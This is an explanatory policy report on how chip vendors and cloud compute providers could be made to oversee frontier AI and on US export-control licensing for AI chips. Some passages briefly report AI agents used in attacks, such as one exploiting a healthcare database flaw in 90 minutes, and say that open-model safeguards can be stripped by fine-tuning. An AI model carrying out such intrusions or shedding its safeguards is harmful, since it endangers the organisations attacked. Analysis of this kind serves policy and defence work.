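# Compliance obligations of chip vendors and cloud providers that supply frontier AI

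## What computing suppliers sell, see and control

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, need hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Some developers own their chips, but many do not. They buy or rent computing power from chip vendors such as Nvidia, server makers, and compute providers, which rent out computing from data centres. Governments, especially the US government, have placed duties on these suppliers. Some duties are binding law, chiefly the export controls that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces. Others are conditions that BIS attaches to particular licences or practices that companies adopt voluntarily, and many exist only as bills and proposals. How much any of these duties can achieve depends on the supplier's place in the supply chain, because a foundry, a data-centre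 landlord and a cloud company learn very different things about the same chip.

### From chip design to AI developer

Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, has other companies manufacture them. A foundry, usually TSMC of Taiwan, prints the circuits on silicon wafers. A packager, which for most AI chips is also TSMC, then joins the processor to stacks of fast memory. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai mount the packaged chips on boards and assemble these into servers. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) takes several of these names from Nvidia's annual report, which also lists Samsung as a foundry and Wistron and Fabrinet as contractors.

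Finished servers go directly to large buyers or to distributors such as TD Synnex, which sell them to smaller firms. The servers are then installed in data centres. Some data centre owners, such as Equinix, act only as landlords, leasing space, power and cooling to tenants that bring their own machines. Compute providers such as CoreWeave rent out the chips themselves. Their basic product is infrastructure as a service (IaaS), meaning raw computing, storage and networking on which customers run their own software. Resellers rent capacity and rent it out again. Microsoft does this with some of the capacity it offers, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a public dataset from the research group Epoch AI. The last company in the supply chain is the developer, such as Anthropic, which rents nearly all the chips it uses.

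One company can fill several links in the supply chain. Google designs chips with Broadcom (*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, 2026), and it also owns data centres, rents out computing and trains the Gemini models. A company's place in the chain also depends on which deals are counted. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), which ranks firms by who supplies whom, puts TSMC, Broadcom and the data-centre company Crusoe near the top. Amazon and Anthropic join the top group when the ranking covers only deals that involve models. The paper bases its ranking on public web sources and describes it as incomplete.

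The supply chain is much more concentrated towards its start. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. US agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Cloud infrastructure scores 1,410, although three companies hold 63% of it. The fast memory beside each AI processor comes from three firms and scores 4,174. Advanced packaging, about 90% of which is done by TSMC, scores 8,100. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits.

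Those market figures are for 2025. TSMC's share of contract chipmaking for chips of all kinds reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Estimates for AI chips differ. Akimitsu attributes about 86% of the supply to a single firm, whereas Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) puts Nvidia at about three-fifths of AI computing power. The gap probably comes from the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres, which add to the world's computing power but make up little of the market for chips on open sale. Ownership is also becoming more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count.

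### What each supplier can see and do

| Link and example | Normally sees | Normally does not see | Can still do after delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer (Nvidia) | Orders, quantities, the immediate buyer | The final owner, if others resell the chips; what the chips run | Refuse repairs, software updates and new orders |
| Foundry (TSMC) | The circuit design, the number of wafers, the designer | Who will buy the finished chips | Refuse the next batch |
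| Packager (TSMC) | The number of finished chips and the memory attached | Who will buy them | Refuse the next batch |
| Server maker (Hon Hai) | Server configuration, serial numbers, delivery address | Later resale; workloads | Refuse repairs and new orders |
| Distributor (TD Synnex) | The buyer, its stated use, the shipping address | Later resale; workloads | Refuse new orders |
| Data-centre owner (Equinix) | The tenant, its floor space, its power draw | The tenant's own customers; workloads | End the lease or cut the power, within the contract |
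| Compute provider (CoreWeave) | The account holder, chip-hours, power, network traffic | The customer's code, data and purpose | Suspend the account at any time |
| Reseller (Microsoft, for capacity it rents) | Its own customer and that customer's bill | Code, data and purpose; some readings from machines it does not run | Close the customer's account |
| AI developer (Anthropic) | Its own code, data and purpose | What some of its users intend | Change, restrict or withdraw the model |

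Chip vendors only partly know where their products go. According to Epoch AI, they book revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler that does not plan to use the chips itself. But vendors can ask who the chips are ultimately for. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) lists warning signs from BIS guidance that a seller can notice, such as a refusal to give the installation address or name the customer's parent company, or a data centre without the power or cooling to run the servers.

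After a chip ships, the vendor has only commercial leverage. It can withhold service, but the chip keeps running without it. US law forbids the vendor to service a controlled item when it knows of an export violation involving that item.

A foundry holds the complete design of a chip but may not know what the chip is for. US rules therefore require the foundry and the packager to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip, unless BIS has approved or authorised the designer or they can show otherwise. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that in November 2026 BIS narrowed the ways to rebut this presumption.

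A compute provider knows much more about its customers than a chip vendor does, and it keeps learning for as long as they stay. For *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) interviewed six commercial providers and read the privacy policies of several to find out what they collect. Providers hold customers' names, bank card details and internet addresses, much of which customers can fake. Billing records show which hardware a customer had and for how many hours, and these are hard for the customer to falsify. For maintenance, providers also log how much power a cluster draws and the traffic between its machines, and some record how hard each chip is working. By design, they cannot see customers' code, training data or settings.

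Suppose a customer runs 20,000 linked chips at a steady load for three months, with little traffic to the outside internet. The provider can infer that the customer is probably training a large model, but not whether the model will predict how proteins fold or guide missiles. It can shut the account, which Heim, Fist and colleagues rate as highly feasible and already common practice. To stop one particular model without shutting the whole account, it would have to look at the customer's code. Because compute providers can keep observing and controlling what customers run, there are proposals that they should secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers do and enforce rules against them.

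When computing is sold through a reseller, the company that runs the machines has the technical readings but knows only the reseller, who knows the user but may not have the readings.

### Why computing power attracts regulators

Besides computing power, AI developers need data, algorithms and skilled people, none of which is easy to count or take away. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) gives four reasons why computing power is different.

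Computing power is detectable because training at the frontier takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. OpenAI's computing capacity was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, as much as 1.5 million American homes use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Computing power is also excludable, since a supplier can give a chip to one party and deny it to another, whereas a copied algorithm or a stolen model can be in any number of places at once.

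The small number of manufacturers makes both properties more useful. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that new chips are easier to track when they come from only a few factories, and urges governments to keep the supply chain narrow for that reason.

The remaining property is that computing power is measurable. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, can report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has landed in the United States since 2022 and about 10% in China; nobody could draw up such a table for algorithms. (Smuggled chips are a weak spot in such counts, and Epoch AI's ownership figures for China leave them out.) US export law has its own unit, total processing performance or TPP. To find a chip's TPP, take its peak speed in trillions of operations per second and multiply by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. The server version of Nvidia's H100,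 a chip from 2022, performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

TPP = 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

The H100 processes 16-bit numbers at half the speed of 8-bit numbers, so multiplying speed by bit length gives the same score for both. The score therefore does not depend on which format the vendor advertises. If the results differ between formats, the highest one counts.

TPP can be added up across chips, so a regulator can set a limit for a whole data centre. BIS did this in its remote access rule of November 2026, which requires a licence for chips bound for data centres that provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or any other place under a US arms embargo. That threshold equals about 760 H100s. Epoch AI's median estimate is that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, more than 2,000 times the threshold.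 TPP is a crude measure because it covers only theoretical peak performance, while real workloads also depend on memory and networking.

None of the four properties is permanent. Better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given ability, and some specialised models never needed much. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundredth of the computing of a model like GPT-4, according to Heim, Anderljung and Belfield. Renting over the internet weakens exclusion, because a user in China can use a chip in a third country. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the concentration of chipmaking may not last. It cites one assessment that Chinese manufacturing is generations behind in key segments and another that Chinese chips are close to recent Western designs.

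So far, these objections have limited force for the very largest projects. Bogaart and colleagues report that new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months. A frontier training cluster is harder to hide than it was in 2024, but a batch of 760 chips becomes harder to track as the market grows.

### Two different risks

People who call for regulating suppliers have two separate worries, which are often confused. One is that a rival state, in US policy mainly China, will obtain powerful chips or the use of them and grow stronger militarily and economically. The other is that a model will do serious harm, perhaps by helping someone make a weapon or by acting against its developer's wishes. The developer's nationality matters little to the second worry, because a company in California can train a dangerous model on chips it bought legally.

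Most US duties on suppliers address the first risk. BIS (2026) said the remote access rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing chip restrictions. Kurland (2026), in *New Export Controls on Remote Access*, also presents the rule as a restriction on China's access. Morrison Foerster attributes all the controls since October 2022 to an effort to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can obtain for frontier models. BIS is also concerned about how people use AI, but the uses it names, in guidance that Morgan Lewis quotes, are military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction in arms-embargoed countries.

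The remote access rule can apply when a Chinese retailer rents 1,000 H100s abroad to forecast demand, but it does not apply when an American start-up rents 100,000 at home and trains a model without any safety testing. This can look odd to anyone concerned about the second risk.

Executive Order 14110, signed by President Biden in October 2023, came closer to addressing the second risk. It required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it directed the Commerce Department to make compute providers identify foreign customers and report those customers' largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

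Suppliers are better equipped to comply with export controls than to judge whether a customer's model is dangerous. Export controls depend mostly on who the customer is and where the chips are, which suppliers can often find out. To judge a model's danger, they would need to see its code, data and behaviour, which they normally cannot.

### Developers that own their data centres

A rule on cloud rental covers only developers that rent computing. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratories work mostly on their parent companies' machines, and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, has owned most of its own. By Epoch AI's median estimates, these five frontier developers had the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025, of which about 3.2 million belonged to the three that rely mainly on in-house capacity. The margins of error are wide and Meta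 rents a little, but a rule confined to rental would have missed roughly half of the five developers' computing.

Google is the clearest example of a company that supplies its own computing power for frontier AI. At the end of 2025 it held more AI computing power than any other company. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* puts its share at around 25% of all AI computing power sold since 2022, and about three-quarters of Google's share runs on chips it designed. A duty to check cloud customers does not apply when Google trains Gemini in its own data centers. Heim, Fist and colleagues would close this gap by counting internal use as well.

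Rules on chip sales could reach even Google, which depends on Broadcom and an outside foundry for its processors. Current US export controls, however, do not stop an American company from buying chips for its own data centres at home.

Companies also move between the two groups. SpaceX built data centres for its own models and now rents some of the capacity to Anthropic and Google. Anthropic was reportedly planning to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026, and a rule on rentals would not cover the work it did on them.

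## Why suppliers might be given responsibility for AI risks, and why not

A supplier's ability to observe a large training run and cut it off does not by itself create a duty to do so. The fullest argument for such a duty is still that of Heim and colleagues (2024), who propose that governments give compute providers four roles in overseeing frontier AI: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer. The full package remains a proposal, which they offer as a conceptual model for debate rather than a finished policy. One of their precedents is aviation regulation, which requires airlines to maintain a security plan, keep passenger records, check identities and refuse to board some passengers. Each of these duties has a counterpart in a data centre.

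### Four roles for compute providers

As a securer, the provider protects its customers' models and data from theft. It guards the building, updates the machines' low-level software, keeps customers' workloads apart and runs the firewalls. Large providers already do this for commercial reasons. Heim and colleagues rate current defences as adequate against opportunists but not against expert attackers with money and patience, and they suggest minimum security standards set by law, like those for health records and defence data.

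As record keepers, providers would retain information about who used how much computing, and when. They already collect much of this for billing, but they would have to keep it in a form that lets investigators trace a harmful system back to whoever built it and lets officials follow trends from anonymised totals. Providers would normally hand over detailed records only in response to a warrant, a legal requirement or a suspected violation, though regulators might routinely require reports of the largest training runs.

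Verifying developers' claims takes more active work. For example, a developer that must notify the government before training a model above a certain size might tell its provider that it is training several smaller, exempt models. The provider can compare that claim with the chip-hours and network traffic in its logs and refer any mismatch to the regulator. Heim and colleagues think spot checks, like selective tax audits, may be enough for less risky work, with continuous monitoring for the riskiest.

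A provider acting as an enforcer withholds computing. It might refuse to start a large run until the customer proves that it has notified the government, slow a suspicious workload, or close the account. Providers can do some of this under their own terms of service. Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that the US government would need new powers to make providers halt a run that breaks a safety rule. Its emergency economic powers cover dealings with foreigners, and the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation, lets it demand information from companies but does not create continuing oversight. Heim and colleagues would also keep enforcement separate from verification, so that a mismatch in the logs could lead to a milder response than a shutdown, and a shutdown could rest on other evidence, such as police intelligence.

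### When a third party should police wrongdoing

Legal scholars have a general theory of making third parties responsible for preventing misconduct. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct they did not commit but could have prevented, such as fraud by an accountant's clients. The case for liability is good when direct enforcement fails and the third party, or gatekeeper, can detect and prevent the misconduct cheaply. Gilson (1990) applied this approach to lawyers whose clients use lawsuits as a tactic, and also considered whether gatekeepers would want the job and whether their clients would let them do it.

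Put in terms of computing, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Penalties aimed directly at the people who misuse AI, or build it recklessly, do not stop enough of them.
2. The supplier can detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.
3. The supplier can prevent it, even if the wrongdoer looks for another supplier.
4. The supplier will act when it should.
5. Therefore the law should make the supplier responsible.

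How well the premises hold depends on the customer.

| Customer of a compute provider | Can the law reach it directly? | Can the provider detect a problem? | Can the provider prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US developer training a frontier model | Yes | It can estimate the size of the run, but not the danger of the model | Usually, since few others could host the run |
| Foreign company training a large model | Often not | Yes, if it knows who the real customer is | Yes, unless a provider elsewhere takes the business |
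| Criminal running a downloaded model on one rented server | Rarely | Seldom, unless a victim complains | Only until the criminal opens another account |

American frontier developers are few, rich and easy to find, so a government can regulate them directly. Compute providers can help by supplying evidence. Heim and colleagues point out that governments often have to rely on what developers report about themselves, and that developers have growing incentives to obscure the facts. Governments could check those reports against a provider's logs. This is a reason to have providers keep records and verify claims, but it gives little reason to hold a cloud company responsible for what its customer's model does later.

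The argument for giving suppliers responsibility applies best when the customer is a foreign company renting a large amount of computing power from an American provider. American regulators cannot easily inspect or fine the company, but the provider can notice the rental and end it. US export rules already single out customers of roughly this kind.

The criminal with one server is the awkward case. Direct enforcement is at its weakest there, and so is detection.

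### Models that nobody can recall

That awkward case has become more important because of open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. A developer that keeps the weights private can ban a user, add a filter or withdraw the model. Once it publishes them, it cannot do any of this for copies that people have already downloaded.

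Users can also remove a published model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on their own examples. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) assessed twenty ways of governing models in use, fifteen of which rely on technology that commercial providers already run. He found that fine-tuning removes the controls inside a model, but that controls a platform applies from outside can persist. The company that hosts the hardware may therefore be the only outside party still able to stop a particular user. This is the strongest recent argument for giving suppliers responsibility, because the developer cannot stop the harm in such cases.

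Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026). The attackers combined automated hacking frameworks with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. An analyst at the security company CrowdStrike said the safeguards on older open models are easy to overcome, and that an attacker who fails can start a new session. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, someone gave an AI agent only rudimentary instructions, and within 90 minutes it had found and exploited a flaw that exposed a database.

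It is less clear how far this supports duties for hosts. Johnson does not report where the attackers ran their models. A compute provider could have closed their accounts after a complaint if they rented servers, but no provider could have acted if they used their own machines. The illegal resellers look like a better target because they sell access to a model running on somebody's servers, and the company that serves the model can look for the account involved and close it.

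The British agency also judged that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The gatekeeper argument depends on gatekeepers being able to prevent wrongdoing at low cost, but it may cost less for hospitals and banks to fix known weaknesses than for every host to police its customers.

Outside parties other than the host are sometimes involved. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026) describes Hugging Face, a site where developers publish open models, as a nearly unavoidable intermediary because it also converts model files and supplies them to the software people use to run models at home. Hugging Face could take down a dangerous model, which would slow new users but would not affect existing copies.

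Ansari discusses two writers who reach nearly opposite conclusions about controlling AI through computing hardware. Alexander argues that capable open models make such control partly obsolete, because people can run them far beyond a few large clouds. Gomes concludes that restricting open models without also governing hardware only moves the risk elsewhere. Much of their disagreement is over how much hardware a dangerous use needs.

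### Dangerous work on less hardware

Running a model often doesn't take much hardware. A model with 600 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, occupies 600 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model fits on eight of them, which is one ordinary AI server. Stored less precisely, at half a byte per parameter, it fits on four. At the same precision, a model with 30 billion parameters takes up 15 gigabytes, which a good gaming computer can hold.

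The work can also be very cheap. In a Dutch government laboratory test, an AI hacking tool called ARTEX took over an outdated server running GitLab, a program for managing software code, in 35 minutes for €2, according to YAC News' *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (2026). Heim and colleagues designed their scheme for customers whose workloads cost tens of millions of dollars or more, and a €2 job would not stand out in billing records.

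Training thresholds can also miss capable models. Ansari gives the example of a capability that would normally take 10²⁶ operations of training. A developer might reach it with 10²⁴, a hundredth as much, by having the model do more computing for each answer, for instance by trying a problem many times. A rule based on training alone would not cover such a model, but its host might still notice, because the extra computing runs on the host's hardware and heavy use leads to a large bill.

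Supporters of supplier oversight can reply that the most capable models still appear first on the largest clusters. Watching those clusters gives governments some warning before a capability reaches cheap hardware, and gives defenders time to fix weaknesses. This seems right, but it makes the benefit of oversight temporary. Heim and colleagues accept that technical change may weaken the method and call for research into other methods. Ansari found that platform controls are less effective on consumer hardware, and that none of his twenty mechanisms was adequate against a capable state running the model itself.

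### Customers with hidden purposes, and customers who leave

Cloud providers can tell little about what a workload is for, even when it is very large. Requiring them to read customers' code would help somewhat, but it would reduce customers' privacy and might infringe their constitutional rights.

The usual reply, that a provider can check a fact without judging a purpose, works for rules about facts, such as who the customer is or how much computing it has used. A bank does not know what most transfers are for, but it can ask a customer to explain an unusual one and report an explanation that makes no sense. Heim and colleagues want compute providers to do the same. But some of the enforcement they have in mind, such as disabling systems that show "undesirable" activity, depends on whether a model is dangerous, and the reply does not help with rules of that kind.

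Customers can also avoid the checks by using a provider in another country. Heim and colleagues warn that if the United States acted alone, risky projects would move to countries with less scrutiny, and some governments might try to attract them, as Ireland attracted multinational companies with low corporate taxes. They propose that a group of countries require their compute providers to carry out the checks, and that the United States and its allies restrict sales of advanced chips to countries that refuse. Their model is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering. Countries must follow its rules if they want easy access to American banks. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that the plan could hurt the American chip industry. It also depends on the United States and its allies staying ahead in chipmaking.

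Leaving a provider is much harder for a frontier developer than for a criminal with one server. Heim and colleagues consider a developer that tries to hide a training run by dividing it among providers. Each new generation of models has typically needed about ten times as much computing power as the last. If the reporting threshold is slightly above what the current generation used, the developer would have to find around ten providers with enough chips and keep each share below the threshold. The training would also run less efficiently.

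Long contracts make it even harder for the largest customers to leave their suppliers. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power. Anthropic is therefore unlikely to leave either supplier to avoid compliance paperwork.

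### Small firms and powerful clouds

Checks have fixed costs, which a small compute provider spreads over fewer customers than Amazon does. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that new duties could keep smaller companies out of the market and concentrate power in the largest cloud providers. They propose limiting the duties to providers that can host frontier work and customers operating at that scale, and helping newcomers with public standards and free tools. They therefore expect little effect on competition.

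This argument is convincing for frontier training, but it is hard to reconcile with the argument from open models. To catch a criminal running an open model on one rented server, a government would have to lower the threshold until it covered almost every small provider and many ordinary customers. It cannot keep the burden that light and also expect providers to find most misuse of open models.

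The worry about large cloud providers is different, because a duty to inspect customers also gives the provider power over them. Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* examines laws that make firms inspect other firms and pressure or punish violators. He considers this a promising tool for regulators short of money and staff, but warns that bad design creates "an expansive area of unaccountable authority". *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise treats the provider's powers as usable for opposite purposes, since a company able to enforce a government's export controls could also run the monitoring and graduated penalties that a shared public computing resource would need.

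The best safeguard is probably to limit what the provider decides. The provider would report facts to a public body, which would decide what to do about them and hear appeals. Emergencies would need an exception, since a provider cannot wait for a hearing while one of its servers is being used to attack a hospital.

### Suppliers with a stake in their customers

The argument for gatekeepers also depends on suppliers acting when they should, and the largest ones have strong reasons not to. Anthropic's ties to its suppliers are unusually well documented because it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Lichtenberg reports that Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4% when trading began, stakes worth about $161 billion and $147 billion at the offer price. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC also bought shares in a private sale alongside the offering, so these chip supply chain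 companies now have a financial interest in Anthropic's success.

Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for the sale, describes the holders of this class as mainly "strategic business partners". Having no vote limits their control over Anthropic, but they would still lose money if the company did badly. If a suspension of service cut Anthropic's share price by a tenth, the two would together lose about $31 billion on paper.

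Suppliers that acted against a customer would risk losing sales. Anthropic has committed to spending about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). A supplier due to receive part of that money has a strong incentive to give the customer the benefit of the doubt.

Google and Amazon are cloud providers to Anthropic and investors in it, but their Gemini and Nova models also compete with its Claude models. Anthropic told investors that its cloud partners "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". It also warned that they might put their own computing needs first and learn things about its operations that would help their rival products. A legal duty to inspect Anthropic's training runs would let them learn more. Such a supplier might be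 too lenient in order to protect its investment or too strict in order to favor its own models, and an outsider could not easily tell which motive lay behind a decision.

A supplier given responsibility for AI risks may also compete with the developer it supplies. According to unnamed sources in *The AI cyber wars are hotting up*, published by the British accountancy body ICAEW, Amazon's chief executive took concerns about an Anthropic model to the White House. Officials then effectively barred Anthropic from offering the model to users outside the United States, and Anthropic withdrew it entirely. If the account is accurate, Amazon may have done what a good gatekeeper should, even at some risk to its investment in Anthropic, but it also had a competitor's reasons to raise concerns.

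Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that when a compute provider and an AI developer are the same firm or close partners, both gain from rapid progress and have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. They propose outside inspection and whistleblower schemes, and in the longer term licences for compute providers and rules to keep them independent of their customers. Strict independence would be hard to achieve now. US rules forbid auditors to own shares in the companies they audit, and a similar rule for compute providers would bar Amazon and Google from checking Anthropic, because both own shares in it, although they hold the relevant logs. It would be more practical for the providers to keep the logs and for a government inspector or an independent auditor to examine them.

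Outside providers will be able to observe less of Anthropic's work if the company runs more of its computing itself. Nolan reports that much of the $895.4 billion relates to Anthropic Direct, the company's own dedicated infrastructure.

### What the argument supports for each kind of supplier

There is a good case for giving compute providers duties that rely on information they already have or can easily get. They can identify customers who rent at frontier scale, keep usage records, compare those records with what the customer has told the government, and end service when an authority orders it. The case is strongest for foreign customers whom regulators cannot otherwise reach. If the provider owns part of the customer, an outside inspector is also needed.

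When customers run open models on small rented servers, the argument for supplier responsibility supports a duty to act on complaints. A host that learns from a victim or the police that one of its servers is being used to break into a hospital's systems can switch the server off, and has little excuse for leaving it on. Monitoring every small customer for criminal activity would be expensive and would probably find little. The argument does not support making a cloud company certify that a customer's model is safe.

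A chip vendor's best chance to act is before delivery, when it can ask who will use the chips, refuse the order or record the sale. Heim and colleagues suggest a registry of sales and transfers of advanced chips, which would help officials check whether a compute provider has declared all its machines. The proposed club of countries would also depend on vendors for its leverage, because a lax data centre needs new chips to take many customers from a strict one.

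There is a reason to hold chip vendors responsible for whom they supply, but little reason to hold them responsible for what a lawful buyer's customers compute, because vendors lose track of their chips after delivery. That would change if vendors could locate or disable their chips remotely.

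## Finding out whether a sale or rental needs a US export licence

Before a controlled chip crosses a border, its seller must work out whether the sale needs a licence from BIS. This duty is legally binding under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. Since 19 November 2026, some data centres outside the United States have had to make the same check before taking on a customer. Whether a licence is needed depends on the item, its destination, who owns the recipient, what the recipient will use it for and what the seller knows.

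Suppose a server maker has an order from a data-centre company in Poland for 100 servers, each with eight Nvidia H100s. The 800 chips have a combined TPP of about 12.6 million.

### What the item is and where it is going

Every item on the US control list has a classification number. AI chips come under 3A090, and the boards and computers that contain them under 4A090. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set the present performance limits. A chip belongs to the top class, 3A090.a, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density (TPP divided by the processor's area in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. The density limit keeps designers from avoiding control by selling one large chip as several small ones. The H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, far above the 4,800 limit.

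Somewhat weaker data-centre chips fall under 3A090.b, and fast memory falls under 3A090.c. Some servers appear elsewhere on the list, usually because they contain encryption. If they also reach the AI limits, their numbers end in ".z", as in 5A992.z.

The H100 is subject to American export law even though TSMC makes it in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule extends the EAR to many foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, software or equipment, and Morrison Foerster notes that BIS has kept the rule's worldwide reach for AI chips. The EAR apply to exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country.

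The next step is to check the destination. Top-class chips need a licence for most countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which BIS maintains for national security concerns, missile concerns and US arms embargoes. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are in D:4. In November 2026 BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it sees a higher than normal risk that chips there will be diverted to people or places it has not authorised. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the remote access rule, allows the Secretary of Commerce to add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

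A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States can still receive chips in the five added countries without a licence, provided the shipments are reported. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says the American-owned companies file these reports monthly, while Morrison Foerster says the duty falls on whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips. A vendor would therefore be unwise to assume that its customer is filing the reports.

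Poland is in none of these groups, so the order for 800 chips passes this step.

### Who owns the recipient

Since 17 November 2023, sellers have needed a licence to supply AI chips to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country in Group D:5, even if the company itself is elsewhere, such as in Poland. BIS gave the example of a Chinese cloud provider operating outside China. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* lists 22 members of Group D:5 as of January 2025, including China, Russia, Iran and Venezuela.

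In 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. The rule had moved this older duty to another part of the regulations, so companies asked whether the duty still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, said that it did. The guidance did not require genuine data-centre operators who were otherwise following the rules to stop using or servicing the chips they had.

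Sellers also have to check the buyer against BIS's lists of restricted companies. A separate rule would extend some of those restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, but BIS (2025) suspended it until 9 November 2026. That date has passed, but BIS may have extended the suspension, so a seller needs to check whether the rule is in force before dealing with a listed company's affiliate.

### What the seller knows about the use

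A licence duty based on destination applies regardless of what the seller knew. If a vendor ships H100s to a Malaysian-owned company in Malaysia without a licence, it cannot defend itself by saying it trusted the customer. Duties based on use, however, generally depend on the seller's "knowledge".

The EAR define "knowledge" broadly. A person has knowledge of a circumstance if they know that it exists or is substantially certain to occur, or if they are aware of a high probability that it exists or will occur. BIS can infer this awareness from evidence that the person consciously disregarded facts they knew or wilfully avoided learning more.

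In the Polish case, the buyer might mention in an email that its main tenant will be "a large internet company from Hangzhou". A sales manager who reads this and asks nothing more probably has knowledge that a Chinese company will use the chips, although nobody has named the company. If the manager asks and receives a plausible customer list and a signed statement that later prove to be forged, the seller has a much better case that it lacked knowledge. The definition therefore gives sellers a reason to check their customers, and BIS says that data centres, foreign foundries and chip exporters must investigate direct and indirect ownership.

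The remote access rule changed the licence requirements in November 2026. Before then, a vendor that knew a Chinese company would rent the chips needed no licence as long as the data centre was in a country such as Poland, no Chinese company owned it, and no military or weapons use was expected.

### What the remote access rule requires

The rule added § 744.24 to the EAR. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips are for a data centre anywhere outside the United States that will provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS reviews applications case by case. The rule uses the term "super intelligence" (SI) because an executive order required agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence".

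The rule covers 3A090 chips other than memory, 4A090 computers, the related ".z" items, and the associated software and technology. Many export controls exempt a foreign product if only a small share of its value is American. This rule has no such exemption, so it still applies when a foreign server maker puts controlled chips into an otherwise foreign machine.

Sites count together towards the threshold if they are "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

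It is less clear whether an operator must also add up the computing power of different customers. One passage of BIS's explanation refers to computing power for "an entity" with headquarters in these places, and others refer to "companies". If two unrelated Chinese tenants have 400 H100s each, neither reaches the threshold alone but their total exceeds it, and a cautious operator would count the total.

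A licence can also become necessary long after the chips arrive. Suppose a data centre in Thailand bought 800 H100s in 2024 to serve local banks. The banks leave in 2027, and a Chinese AI laboratory offers to rent all the chips. Nothing crosses a border, but the EAR treat a change of use within a foreign country as a transfer. The owner or operator must obtain a licence before it accepts the laboratory as a tenant, even if it took no part in the original export. It would also need a licence before letting a Chinese tenant expand from 600 H100s, about 9.5 million TPP, to 800.

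This is a large change for compute providers outside the United States, some of which have never dealt with BIS. A vendor makes its decision once, at the sale, but a provider has to monitor its customers' ownership and the size of their rentals for as long as it has the chips.

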